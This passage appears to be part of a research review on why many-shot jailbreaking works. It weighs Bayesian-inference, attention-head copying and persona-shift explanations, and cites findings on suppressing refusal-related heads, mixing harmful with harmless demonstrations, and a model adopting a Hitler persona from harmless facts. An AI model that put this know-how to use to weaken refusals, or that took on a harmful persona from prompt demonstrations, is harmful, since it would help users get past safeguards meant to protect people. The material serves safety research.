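Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2, Mistral 7B and several GPT models up to GPT-4, all now long out of date. With 50 real flips and 25 invented ones, most of the models passed, though GPT-4 failed for two of the three coins. Failures were more common with 100 invented flips. When the test used numbers from a bell curve instead of coin flips, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed a simple task about symptoms and diseases, written in ordinary words. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

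They concede that long runs are a harsh test, because small lapses accumulate. If a model has a 1% chance of going astray at each step, it has a 22% chance of doing so within 25 steps and a 63% chance within 100. The test also differs from many-shot jailbreaking, in which the attacker writes all the demonstrations and the model adds nothing until the final answer, so a tendency to drift when reading its own output may not matter there.

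Sensitivity to order matters more, because shuffling the demonstrations should change nothing if they are independent evidence. When Xie and colleagues tried every ordering of the same four examples, the accuracy of their own small networks varied by 10 to 40%. GPT-3 had shown similar sensitivity. The effect may fade in prompts with hundreds of examples, but a strictly Bayesian account that treats demonstrations as independent cannot explain it.

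Another result from Falck and colleagues supports the idea of discounting. A Bayesian reasoner's uncertainty about a coin should shrink at a known rate as flips accumulate, but the uncertainty of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 shrank more slowly. A constant like Arora's K cannot explain this, because counting every flip at, say, half its value would leave the rate unchanged. The models behaved more as though each additional flip counted for less than the one before.

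Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, reached a more favourable conclusion, also using coins and open models from 2024 or earlier. Before seeing any flips, all the models gave heads a higher probability than tails. Telling a model in words that the coin was biased did little, particularly if it was a base model. Showing it flips worked better: as few as three improved the predictions significantly, although even 100 did not remove the error. Gupta and colleagues attribute most of the remaining error to poor priors rather than faulty updating. They test only whether the predictions are consistent with Bayes' rule, and don't claim that the models are explicitly Bayesian.

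They also switched coins without warning. The first 50 flips came from a coin that landed heads 75% of the time, and the next 50 from one that landed heads 25% of the time. Ordinary Bayesian updating, which counts every flip equally, did not match the models' predictions, but updating that gives older flips less weight matched some of them almost perfectly. Each new flip multiplies the weight of all earlier flips by a fixed factor, and the best-fitting factor ranged from 0.31 to 0.91 depending on the model. A flip ten places back keeps about 39% of its weight at 0.91, but less than a thousandth at 0.47, the value for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

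Giving more weight to recent flips can be rational when the coin might change, as it did in this experiment. But this fading memory is a poor explanation for the slow rise in many-shot jailbreaking. Even with a factor of 0.91, a model would almost stop responding to further evidence of the same kind after about 50 flips, whereas Claude 2.0's compliance was still climbing at 205 demonstrations. Either full demonstrations influence the model for longer than coin flips do, or the slowdown has another cause.

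A more recent test, *BayesBench* (2026), complicates the idea that models discount evidence. It gave models one coin flip per turn for 100 turns and compared each prediction with the correct one, (1 + heads) / (2 + flips), which is about 75% after 75 heads in 100 flips. The models' predictions usually moved in the right direction. Smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, but larger ones frequently became far too confident, moving towards 0% or 100%.

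If larger models overreact to demonstrations in the same way, they should need fewer of them, as the larger models in the Claude 2.0 family did. But copying would also produce this overconfidence, because a model that repeats the most common outcome so far will output "heads" nearly every time.

Part of the disagreement is about what "Bayesian" means. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on mixtures of simple tasks, such as estimating the proportions of coloured balls in an urn. They compared each network with two ideal reasoners. The first had memorised the training urns and assumed that every new urn was one of them, while the second allowed for any urn. Networks trained for a long time on few urns behaved like the first reasoner, and those trained on many urns behaved like the second.

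Earlier researchers called this second kind of behaviour non-Bayesian, because memorising would have predicted the training data better. Wurgaft and colleagues reply that it is Bayesian for a reasoner that prefers simple solutions and learns from data at a diminishing rate. With these two assumptions and three adjustable numbers, they predicted their networks' behaviour almost perfectly throughout training. They think the useful question is under what assumptions in-context learning is Bayesian.

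That is a fair answer to Falck and colleagues, but it weakens the claim. Almost any pattern of predictions is Bayesian under some prior, so calling a model's predictions Bayesian explains little unless someone fixes the prior in advance. The diminishing rate is also less directly relevant to many-shot jailbreaking than it looks. In Wurgaft and colleagues' formula, N is the number of training steps. Bigelow and colleagues used the same form with N as the number of demonstrations in a prompt, but learning from demonstrations is a different process from training.

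The networks that Xie and colleagues tested could not learn from unfamiliar sources, but they had been trained on only five sources. The urn results show that a network trained on enough variety can handle a task that was not in its training, so a large model might follow demonstrations of behaviour that its training text never contained.

### Mixed and varied demonstrations

Zhang and colleagues applied the log-odds formula directly to jailbreaks. They treat a model as having a safe mode and a harmful mode, and post-training makes the harmful mode unlikely but not impossible. Harmful demonstrations add to the log odds of the harmful mode, and refusals or harmless answers subtract from them. Compliance should therefore depend on the share of harmful demonstrations as well as their number. Compliance should also be higher when the demonstrations cover varied subjects, because they are then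 less redundant.

They found both patterns in seven models that accept images as well as text, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.5, so examples in the prompt can still shift the behaviour of models much newer than those in the 2024 study. The prompts were short and the attacks also altered the images or wording, so the experiments did not test many-shot jailbreaking alone. Some models gave harmful answers fairly often without any demonstrations.

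The effect of the share is stronger support for the theory than the effect of variety, because it follows from the log-odds formula without extra assumptions. The effect of variety follows only from the redundancy penalty, which Zhang and colleagues added to capture it. The older experiment, in which demonstrations about discrimination alone failed to make Claude 2.0 help with deception, is independent evidence that variety matters. Both effects are only trends in the predicted direction, and a copying mechanism would also predict the effect of the share, since a prompt with more refusals has more refusals to copy.

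Zhang and colleagues also looked for the two modes inside one of the models, Qwen3-VL-8B. They recorded its internal activations under different sets of demonstrations and found that two clusters described the activations better than one, three or four. But the researchers had varied the prompts, so the two clusters might reflect two broad kinds of prompt rather than two modes in the model.

### What would count against the account

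The log-odds formula predicts that exchanges a refusing assistant and a complying one would both produce have no effect, however many the prompt contains. Kim and colleagues found that harmless text weakens refusals, but their prompts included a role-playing instruction. If the result held up without that instruction, inference from demonstrations could not be the whole explanation.

If the prompt makes it clear that someone else wrote the compliant replies, they should be weaker evidence of how this assistant behaves. Their likelihood ratios would then be closer to 1, and compliance should rise more slowly as demonstrations are added. Changing the speaker labels gave mixed results, but this is an imperfect test because a model can relearn the labels from the prompt. A cleaner test would state who wrote the replies in a way that the model could not relearn.

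The formula has no term for what the model would gain by complying, so two prompts that give the same evidence about the source should produce the same compliance, whether or not complying would please anyone in the conversation. A consistent difference in compliance would suggest a social motive. This is hard to test, because an approving audience may itself be evidence about the kind of conversation taking place.

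Because priors are easy to adjust after the fact, the fairest test of the inference account is to predict results in advance. Researchers could use short prompts to estimate a model's prior and the strength of each demonstration, then predict how many demonstrations a jailbreak would need when they changed the subject, mixed in refusals or shuffled the order. Arora and colleagues' 5% test is a step in this direction, but only on an artificial language. If such predictions repeatedly failed on large models while those from a simpler rule succeeded, that would be strong evidence against the inference account.

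## Is the model copying a pattern, and which parts of the network do it?

Bayes' rule can describe how a model's predictions change without identifying the parts of the network that change them. The copying account is based on one candidate for those parts, a kind of circuit that repeats patterns from earlier in the text.

### How a network copies

A transformer holds a list of numbers for each token, and each of its layers adds to those numbers. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. At each token, a head computes a query and compares it with a key computed at every earlier token. The closer the match, the larger that earlier token's share of the head's attention, and the shares add up to 1. The head then combines information from the earlier tokens in proportion to their shares and adds the result to the current token's numbers.

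Elhage, Nanda and colleagues showed in 2021 how two attention heads in different layers can work together to repeat a sequence. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the circuit with the word "waxwing", which a model may split into the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing". In the example, the word appears once in a text, and the token "w" later appears again.

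1. In an earlier layer, a head at each token copies information from the token just before it. The position of the first "ax" now also carries the information that "w" preceded it.
2. In a later layer, an induction head at the second "w" computes a query that matches positions preceded by "w". Most of its attention goes to the earlier "ax".
3. The induction head copies "ax" to the current position, which raises the probability that "ax" comes next.

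Once the model has written "ax", the same two heads make "wing" more probable. The circuit doesn't depend on what the tokens mean, so it can also repeat a string of nonsense.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that these heads might account for most in-context learning in large transformers, though they called their evidence preliminary and indirect. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of research on attention, counts six lines of evidence in their work. One is that induction heads form during the same short window of training in which the model becomes much better at using earlier text. No change in the training settings was scheduled for that point, and the same thing happened in small models trained on different data.

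The model's errors also looked like the result of copying. Olsson and colleagues compared a model's predictions on the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* before and after the window. The later model did worse where a token reappeared but was followed by something different from what had followed it earlier in the text.

Timing is weaker evidence than it first seemed. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) describes a training method that gives a model no credit for predicting tokens that an induction circuit could have predicted. Models trained this way had fewer and weaker induction heads and did not go through the sudden change during training. They could still learn from examples to do tasks whose answers did not appear in the prompt, as a many-shot jailbreak requires.

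### Why copying words is not enough

The last request in a many-shot prompt differs from all the earlier ones, and so does its answer. An induction head can supply only what the new answer shares with the demonstrated ones, such as a layout or an opening phrase. It cannot supply instructions that are not in the prompt, so it cannot explain why Claude 2.0 helped with deception after demonstrations on other subjects.

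*What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* (Dai and Patel, 2026) shows that a model can copy the opening phrase of the demonstrated answers and still refuse. Dai and Patel gave models 64 demonstrations, half of them harmful, in which every answer opened with the same stock phrase. When the phrase was an offer to help, Llama 3.1 8B repeated it in 51.5% of its refusals. When the phrase was a neutral label, it did so in 86.9% of them. These results are evidence against one argument that a defender of literal copying could make, which is that an induction head only needs to copy an opening that agrees to help, and the rest of the answer may follow because agreement makes refusal unlikely.

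Gemma 4 31B, a 2026 model from Google, behaved differently. It copied the friendly phrase in 52.1% of the answers where it complied and 0.1% of those where it refused. This correlation probably arose because refusal replaced the whole answer, not because the phrase caused compliance.

Some attention heads copy meanings instead of words. Feucht and colleagues found heads that attend to the end of a multi-token word and copy the whole concept. When they disabled 32 of the ordinary induction heads in Llama 2 7B, the model paraphrased a sentence it had previously repeated word for word. Disabling the concept heads instead made the model worse at translating and naming synonyms, but it could still copy text verbatim. Concept copying is much more flexible than copying words, but the meaning still has to be somewhere in the prompt, so it doesn't explain a harmful answer on a new subject either.

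### Heads that carry the task

If many-shot jailbreaking works by copying, the model must therefore be copying something more abstract, such as the relation between requests and answers. Function-vector heads are a plausible source of this abstract pattern. They carry a compact summary of the demonstrated task. When researchers extract that summary and add it to the model's activations on another prompt, the model can perform the task without useful demonstrations.

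Feucht and colleagues show how this differs from copying a concept. They took the output of concept heads while a model translated a word from Spanish to Italian, and inserted it while the model translated a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model then wrote the Spanish prompt's word in Chinese. In a similar test, inserting the output of function-vector heads made the model keep its original word but write it in the other prompt's target language.

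In a jailbreak, the corresponding summary might amount to "answer the request, whatever it is", which the model could apply to a request unlike any in the prompt. This brings the copying account close to the inference account, because a network might represent the latent task it has inferred as a summary of the demonstrated task. The copying account still differs in claiming that a few identifiable attention heads produce the behavior and that this requires no wider change in the model's beliefs or character.

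Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 base models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To find induction heads, they gave each model 50 random tokens followed by the same 50 again, and measured how strongly each head attended to the token that should come next. To find function-vector heads, they shuffled the answers in a set of demonstrations to hide the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on unshuffled prompts and measured how much the correct answer's probability recovered.

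The top 2% of heads on the induction measure were mostly different from the top 2% on the function-vector measure. Seven models had no overlap, and the other five had between 5% and 15%. But the two scores were correlated. In most models, a typical function-vector head scored higher on the induction measure than 90 to 95% of all heads.

Yin and Steinhardt then disabled between 1% and 20% of the heads by replacing their outputs with averages. They tested the models on 19 tasks, with 100 prompts per task and ten demonstrations per prompt. Disabling function-vector heads reduced accuracy more than disabling induction heads in every model, and the gap was wider in larger models. Disabling induction heads still reduced accuracy more than disabling random heads, largely because some induction heads also carried function vectors. When they left the top function-vector heads intact, disabling induction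 heads in models with more than a billion parameters reduced accuracy about as little as disabling random heads. Disabling function-vector heads while leaving the top induction heads intact still reduced accuracy substantially.

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, found that removing the 1% and 3% of heads that best matched repeated tokens impaired learning from a few examples. They called these heads essential and suggested that the heads match patterns in a "fuzzy" way. Yin and Steinhardt's results suggest that some of these heads had two functions, which would explain why Crosbie and Shutova reached a different conclusion.

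Olsson and colleagues used a different measure, which compares how well a model predicts the 500th token of a text with how well it predicts the 50th. Yin and Steinhardt found that, by this measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, though the difference shrank as models grew. Getting better at predicting a long document is a different skill from learning a task from ten examples. A many-shot jailbreak is closer to the second, but its prompts are as long as documents, so it isn't obvious which result applies.

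The comparison may also favour function-vector heads because of how the heads were selected. The researchers chose induction heads for where they attend in random text, and function-vector heads for their effect on in-context tasks. They tested the heads on different tasks from those used to choose them, which rules out simple memorisation of the test, but a head chosen because it helps with 26 in-context tasks will probably help with others.

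In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around training step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads started out as induction heads, but no function-vector heads became induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that learning to copy tokens may help models develop the more abstract mechanism.

All of this concerns harmless tasks in older models that had no trained refusals to overcome. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) studied something closer to unwanted behaviour by giving models demonstrations with false answers. Up to a certain layer, the models' internal predictions were similar whether the demonstrations were true or false. After that layer, false demonstrations made the predictions steadily less accurate. The researchers traced part of this loss of accuracy to heads in late layers that attended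 to the false answers and copied them, and disabling those heads reduced the loss. These prompts were short too, and copying explains a repeated wrong answer more easily than it explains a new harmful one.

### A power law from one attention head

In the toy model that Anil and colleagues used to derive a power law, the single head that averages the demonstrations is a simplified function-vector head. Each of the n demonstrations gets the same share of this head's attention, and the token marking the start of the text gets the remainder, which is

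c / (n + c)

Here c measures how strongly the head attends to the start token compared with a single demonstration. If c is 10, the start token gets half the attention after 10 demonstrations, a tenth after 90 and a hundredth after 990.

In the simplest case, the prompt repeats the same demonstration, and the head could be an induction head. Every demonstration supplies the same information, so only the start token keeps the head's output from reaching its eventual value. That token's share of the attention shrinks roughly as 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations, so the gap between the output and its eventual value follows a power law with an exponent of 1.

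Ordinary demonstrations vary. In a prompt such as "banana: yellow, grass: green, blood: red, sky:", each pair supplies a common part, which is to name the colour, and a part of its own, such as "say red". Averaging preserves the common part while the individual parts increasingly cancel. What remains of them shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so 100 demonstrations leave about a tenth as much as one does. This is larger than the start token's effect, and it gives an exponent of 1/2 for a single prompt. (The exponent of 1 given earlier for averaging applies to the expected success rate over many prompts.)

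Anil and colleagues connect the head's output to compliance by treating the rest of the network as a smooth function and approximating it with a straight line near the output's limit. The probability of a successful attack then approaches its final value at the same rate as the head's output. The negative log-likelihood also converges at that rate if the final probability isn't zero, and it levels off above zero if the final probability is below 1.

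The toy model explains rather well one of the main measurements from the 2024 tests, that post-training mostly changed the intercept. In the toy model, the exponent comes from averaging, while the size of the remaining gap depends on how the rest of the network responds to the head. Post-training could change that response without changing the averaging. But the toy model also gives every network the same exponent, whereas larger models in the Claude 2.0 family had larger exponents. Its straight-line approximation also works only when the output is already close to its limit, so the derivation doesn't cover the first few demonstrations, when refusal is still strong.

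Both mechanisms are still proposals, which Anil and colleagues left to later work to test.

### The prompt as a small change in weights

Chen and colleagues' comparison between demonstrations and fine-tuning belongs to a wider line of research, which describes the effect of a prompt as if it had changed the network's weights. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, give an exact version. After an attention layer, a transformer multiplies the result by a matrix of weights, W. Let a be the attention output at the final token without the demonstrations, and a + d the output with them. The demonstrations change the next result from Wa to W(a + d). The network would produce the same result without any demonstrations if its weights were W + ΔW, where

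ΔW = (Wd)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

and ‖a‖ is the length of a. Multiplying ΔW by a gives Wd, which is exactly the part that was missing. With single numbers in place of matrices, take W = 2, a = 3 and d = 1.5. The output with demonstrations is 2 × 4.5 = 9, and a weight of 3 gives the same output without them, since 3 × 3 = 9. Of all the changes that would work, this one is the smallest. It is also very simple in form, since it changes the layer's response along only one direction of its input.

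This is a different kind of claim from the copying account. The network computes an induction circuit as it reads. The weight change would have given the same output, but the network never makes it, which is why Dherin and colleagues call it implicit. Both descriptions can be true. If an induction head or a function-vector head produces d, the formula expresses that head's effect as a weight change.

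The formula also holds for any prompt, including irrelevant text, and even for a network with random weights, so it cannot explain why compliant demonstrations in particular lead to compliance. Each final token also has its own ΔW, whereas real fine-tuning makes one change that applies to every later input.

Dherin and colleagues also show that adding tokens one at a time produces a series of weight changes resembling gradient descent, the method developers use to train networks. They acknowledge that the resemblance is partly algebraic, because anyone can write a series of additions in that form. But in a simplified network with specially chosen weights, the series amounts to one actual training step on a prediction problem. Their experiments involve learning linear functions and do not test overriding refusals.

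Kaneko and Baldwin (2026), in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, compare in-context learning with reinforcement learning instead. Their prompts contain several answers to one request, each with a numerical score. They prove that an attention layer with suitable weights could combine the answers in proportion to their scores. Under further simplifying conditions, this combination matches a policy-gradient update, a standard way of making rewarded outputs more likely. They don't claim that trained models use this construction.

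Kaneko and Baldwin then tested five open models with eight scored answers per prompt. Answers with higher scores gained more probability, with rank correlations between 0.44 and 0.74 depending on the model and task. When the scores were shuffled, the correlations fell to about zero. A circuit that copied every answer equally would not have produced this pattern. But the prompts ended by asking for an answer with a higher score, so the models may just have been following that instruction. The result is only loosely connected to many-shot jailbreaking, because jailbreak demonstrations carry no scores and Kaneko and Baldwin used at most 32 examples.

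### Heads that continue and heads that refuse

To explain a jailbreak, the copying account also has to explain how the demonstrations weaken or overpower refusal.

In *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026) found evidence that some attention heads in Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct help a jailbreak succeed while others hinder it. The jailbreak they studied relies on a small change in the layout of a prompt. They identified the heads that most affected the outcome and switched them off one at a time. If the jailbreak then succeeded more often, they called the head a safety head, and if it succeeded less often, a continuation head. On one set of requests, the jailbreak succeeded against Llama 2 16% of the time. Amplifying three safety heads reduced this to 4.4%, and amplifying three continuation heads raised it to 64.2%.

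The name "continuation head" suggests more than the test establishes. Any head whose removal makes the jailbreak fail would qualify, whether it copies earlier text, represents the task or helps to write fluent sentences. The safety heads in Llama 2 mostly affected whether the model recognised a request as harmful, while those in Qwen2.5 mostly affected whether it refused. Deng and colleagues did not test prompts with many demonstrations, and they say that other kinds of attack remain to be explored.

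*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) studied jailbreaks that wrap a request in extra text. The wrappers drew attention towards themselves equally whether or not the model complied. Finding that a head attends to the demonstrations in a many-shot prompt would therefore not show that the head causes compliance. Completely removing a few carefully chosen heads did reduce harmful compliance, mostly without affecting ordinary requests, but weakening them had small and inconsistent effects.

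In *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, Yin, Han and Li (2026) examined whether a model that complies still represents the request as harmful. They compared requests that Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B refused with jailbreak versions that succeeded. In each model, about 20 attention heads, mostly in early layers, contributed less to refusal under attack. A similar number, mostly in the middle layers, contributed more under attack. When they suppressed eight heads from the first group in Llama 3, it complied with 95% of harmful requests that it had almost always refused. Suppressing 21 randomly chosen heads led it to comply with only about 4%.

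So a jailbreak can succeed by blocking a small part of the refusal process while signs of harm remain elsewhere in the network. The attacks included many-shot prompts, but the researchers analysed all the successful attacks together. Out of roughly 10,000 attempts, only 378 pairs for Llama 2 and 176 for Llama 3 met their conditions, so many-shot prompts could behave differently from the rest without changing the overall result much.

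*HARC* (2026) reports that in Llama 3.1 8B, the activation directions that represent harmfulness and refusal differ most in late layers. An input could then activate the harmfulness direction without activating the refusal direction. The paper proposes this as a hypothesis about certain successful jailbreaks, not about many-shot prompts in particular.

Many-shot prompts may differ, because Chen and colleagues found that activations drift towards those typical of harmless requests, which suggests that the signal of harm itself may fade. The findings are compatible if the overall representation shifts while certain heads keep responding to harm. Someone would have to measure both on the same many-shot prompts to find out.

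If the harm signal persists, that would count against the idea that demonstrations work by making the request look innocent. It would fit equally well with a model that continues a pattern despite detecting the harm and with one that has changed persona, since a villain would also know that the request is harmful.

### Which demonstrations have an effect?

Dai and Patel did use long prompts, with up to 128 demonstrations, on four models, including recent ones. They did not examine the models' internals, but their results narrow down what the models could be copying. They mixed demonstrations of an assistant answering harmful requests with demonstrations of it answering ordinary ones. If the model copied a simple rule such as "the assistant complies", both kinds should have had the same effect, but they did not.

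They did not, in any of the models. Dai and Patel estimated the effect of each kind with the equation

log odds of compliance = β₀ + β₁ log(harmful demonstrations + 1) + β₂ log(harmless demonstrations + 1)

β₂ is positive if harmless demonstrations make harmful compliance more likely and negative if they make it less likely. The table's last column shows each value as the effect of adding 31 harmless demonstrations to a prompt that had none.

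| Model | β₂ | Change in the odds of compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.201 | down 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.178 | down 46% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | −0.012 | no significant change |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.032 | up 12% |

An averaging head like the one in the toy model would explain the results for Gemma and Llama. Harmless demonstrations would take up some of its attention and pull the average back towards ordinary helpfulness. But the same head should also have produced a decrease in OLMo, and it did not. The toy model also gives every demonstration equal weight, so their order should not matter, but rearranging the same 64 demonstrations changed compliance by 13 to 35 percentage points in the three models other than GPT-OSS-20B.

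Results from an earlier version of OLMo suggest that the difference may come from training after supervised fine-tuning. After supervised fine-tuning on example answers, β₂ was +0.092, so harmless demonstrations increased harmful compliance. The effect disappeared after the next stage, in which developers trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers. If general copying circuits form early in pre-training, as they did in the Pythia models, this later training may have changed which demonstrations the model treats as relevant to a harmful request. A copying account then has to include whatever makes that distinction, which makes it harder to tell apart from an account in which the model infers a task or a character.

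GPT-OSS-20B, an open model OpenAI released in 2025, had a low rate of harmful compliance throughout. Dai and Patel suspect that OpenAI had trained it against prompts of this kind. If so, a model can have ordinary copying circuits and still resist many-shot jailbreaking.

### The missing experiment

The studies that identify particular heads used short prompts or other jailbreaks, or combined many-shot prompts with other attacks. A direct test would measure the full many-shot curve in an open assistant, then measure it again in separate runs with the function-vector heads, the induction heads, or randomly chosen heads disabled.

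If function-vector heads produce the effect, disabling them should make each additional demonstration raise compliance by less. It should also impair learning from harmless demonstrations, but have little effect on how the model responds to a harmful request with no demonstrations, because there is no pattern to copy. Researchers could also run the reverse experiment by extracting the function vector from a many-shot prompt and adding it to the model's activations on a prompt with no demonstrations. Refusals should then weaken, even though the prompt contains no dialogue from which the model could draw conclusions.

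If researchers disabled enough of these heads to ruin ordinary in-context learning and the curve kept its slope, that would be strong evidence against the account. It would be weaker evidence against the account if the heads affected only tone and layout, while the model's compliance came from elsewhere.

Researchers can also test the copying account by changing the prompt, without looking inside the network. If the model is only copying the pattern in the text, a sentence saying that the dialogue came from a novel, or that a stranger wrote the replies, should make little difference as long as the pattern stays the same. A plain description of an assistant that always complies should have much less effect than demonstrations, because a description contains no pattern to repeat. If a short description worked as well as a hundred examples, copying could not be the main cause.

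## Is the model taking on a different character?

The persona account holds that a many-shot prompt changes which character the model is writing. On this account, language models predict text in a similar way to readers of fiction. Once a novel has established that a character is ruthless, readers expect ruthlessness even in scenes unlike any they have read so far. A copying mechanism, by contrast, needs a pattern to repeat.

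### An author with many characters

Predicting text often means predicting people. Marks and colleagues give the example of a short story completed by a base model. Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. To write this, the model has to keep track of what each character wants and what Linda doesn't know. Pre-training rewards the model for predicting a huge variety of people in this way, including politicians, forum users and fictional villains.

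Marks and colleagues say others had the idea before them, including Jacob Andreas, who wrote in 2022 about the models of agents that a text predictor acquires. In 2023 Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds argued in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* that a chatbot's behaviour is best understood as role-play, and that this is safer than attributing human mental states to it. The persona selection model of 2026 adds that pre-training gives the network its range of characters, and that post-training refines one of them, the Assistant, and makes it the default.

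Some of the evidence comes from the activations of several models, where Marks and colleagues describe a direction they call the "Assistant Axis". The Assistant is near one end, close to helpful human professionals. The same direction exists before post-training, which suggests that developers select and adjust a character that was already available. Emotional conversations can move a model away from the Assistant end, making its behaviour less like the Assistant's. Marks and colleagues caution that researchers may overestimate the share of features that survive from pre-training, because these may be easier to interpret than features that post-training creates.

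### What a character brings along

To predict the effect of a training example, Marks and colleagues ask what sort of character would give that answer to that request. The same question applies to demonstrations in a prompt. Someone who gives reckless financial advice is probably careless about other things too, so demonstrations of one bad behaviour should also bring out other traits of the kind of person who behaves that way. This prediction distinguishes the account from the others, because if the model had only inferred the task "recommend risky investments", or copied the pattern, its advice about friendship should not change.

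The prediction depends on which character the demonstrations suggest. Insults suggest hostility, but answering a dangerous question may suggest only that the assistant is very obliging. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) tested a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained to answer every query and had never trained to refuse. They judged 7% of its responses misaligned because it behaved badly in a few narrow areas, such as replies to vulnerable users, but it showed no general malice. If a many-shot prompt produces a similar character, the model could comply with everything without wishing to harm anyone.

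Defenders of the persona account have to say in advance which character the model takes on. Otherwise, they could say the model is playing a villain if its harmful behavior spreads to other topics and an obliging assistant if it doesn't, and no result could count against the account. An older finding, that demonstrations about discrimination did not get Claude 2.0 to help with deception, already rules out the crudest version, in which any harmful answer makes the model a generally harmful assistant.

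### Measuring a change of persona

Bigelow and colleagues used five questionnaires to measure how quickly demonstrations bring out a persona. Three cover the "dark triad" of psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people), and the other two cover moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. Each has 1,000 questions asking whether a statement is something the model would say. The persona's answer is "yes" to half of them and "no" to the rest, so a model that simply repeated "yes" would match it only half the time.

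Each prompt contained up to 128 answered questions, laid out as a chat between a user and an assistant. The researchers measured the probability that the model assigned to the persona's answer to a new question from the same questionnaire. They did most of this work on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and repeated it on Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, all small models from 2024.

They also used activation steering, which adds a chosen direction to the model's internal activations. To find the direction for each persona, they averaged the activations at the end of prompts that expressed the persona and subtracted the average for contrasting prompts. They multiplied this direction by a number, m, before adding it. A positive m pushes the model towards the persona, and a negative m pushes it away.

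One equation describes both influences:

log odds = a m + b + γ N^(1−α)

The left side compares the probability of the persona's answer with that of the opposite answer. On the right, as in the inference account, b is the prior log odds, γ is the strength of the evidence, N is the number of demonstrations and α is the rate at which the growth in evidence slows. The new term, a m, adds a to the log odds for each unit of steering, whatever the prompt contains. Bigelow and colleagues interpret steering as a change in the prior and demonstrations as evidence.

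To turn log odds L into a probability, one computes 1 / (1 + e^(−L)), which gives an S-shaped curve. With steering included, the earlier formula for the crossover point, where the two answers are equally likely, becomes

N* = [−(a m + b) / γ]^(1 / (1−α))

With the invented numbers from the inference account (b = −9.21, γ = 0.693 and α = 0.5), an unsteered model reaches the crossover point at 177 demonstrations. Steering that adds 2 to the log odds lowers this to about 108, and steering that subtracts 2 raises it to about 262. Near the crossover point, a small change in steering or prompt length can therefore change behaviour a lot.

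The researchers fitted the four constants to the model's average behaviour, then predicted results at steering strengths they had left out of the fit. They also compared predicted and observed crossover points. The table gives the correlations, where 1 is a perfect linear match.

| Test | Held-out probabilities | Crossover points |
|---|---|---|
| Personas, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Personas, Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.98 | 0.91 |
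| Personas, Gemma 2 9B | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Personas, Llama 3.1 70B | 0.98 | not given |
| Traits that models readily endorse | 0.87 | not given |
| Sentiment task with permuted labels | 0.96 | not given |

Llama 3.1 70B needed only a few demonstrations to begin matching the personas, far fewer than the smaller models.

These correlations are impressive, but the test is easier than it sounds. The held-out points come from the same model and questionnaire as the fitted ones and differ only in steering strength, so a smooth surface with four adjustable constants should be able to predict them by interpolation.

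The last row fits the persona account least well. The model had to label the sentiment of sentences from financial news, but the demonstrations had permuted the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative". Learning the new labels took more demonstrations than adopting a persona, yet the same equation fitted well. Relabelling sentences involves no character, so the equation describes how models switch between two ways of answering, and adopting a persona is only one example of this.

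Steering gives somewhat better support, because the direction came from the persona and pushing along it had much the same effect as adding demonstrations. But two unrelated influences on the same answer could also add up this way. Steering worked only within a limited range, and at large values of m the answers drifted towards an even split between yes and no, even in long prompts. It had no clear effect in Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that such a model may represent beliefs in a form their method can't capture, or that the method found a poor direction.

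The experiment also doesn't test the distinctive prediction, spillover into other topics, because the demonstrations and the test question always came from the same questionnaire. A model that gives psychopathic answers after seeing 100 of them has learned to continue the questionnaire, and testing for spillover would require asking it about something else.

### A character made from harmless facts

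In early 2026, researchers filled a prompt with true, innocuous facts about Adolf Hitler, written as questions and answers in the first person. The facts covered things like his birthplace, daily habits and taste in music, and no single fact identified him. After about six of them, Llama 3.3 70B tended to identify itself as Hitler. Its average alignment score on unrelated questions fell from about 92 to 53 on a scale from 0 to 100.

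That figure comes from five questions chosen to reveal misalignment. On a broader set of 38 questions, the score fell only from about 91 to 74, because many of them have little to do with Hitler's character. GPT-4.1 took on the identity nearly as readily, but its score on the five questions fell only to between 70 and 80.

This result is very hard to explain as copying, because the prompt contained nothing harmful to repeat and the model's changed answers had to come from what it already knew about the man. A pattern alone was also not enough to change the persona. Up to 90 examples about German cities, Israeli dishes or bird names had essentially no effect on it, perhaps because they don't point to any well-known person.

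But the model may have treated the prompt as a riddle. A cooperative reader given a series of clues about somebody's life might guess whose life it is and answer accordingly, assuming the user wants this. Llama 3.3 70B's responses to similar prompts have sometimes included a remark that the user seemed to be piecing together a profile.

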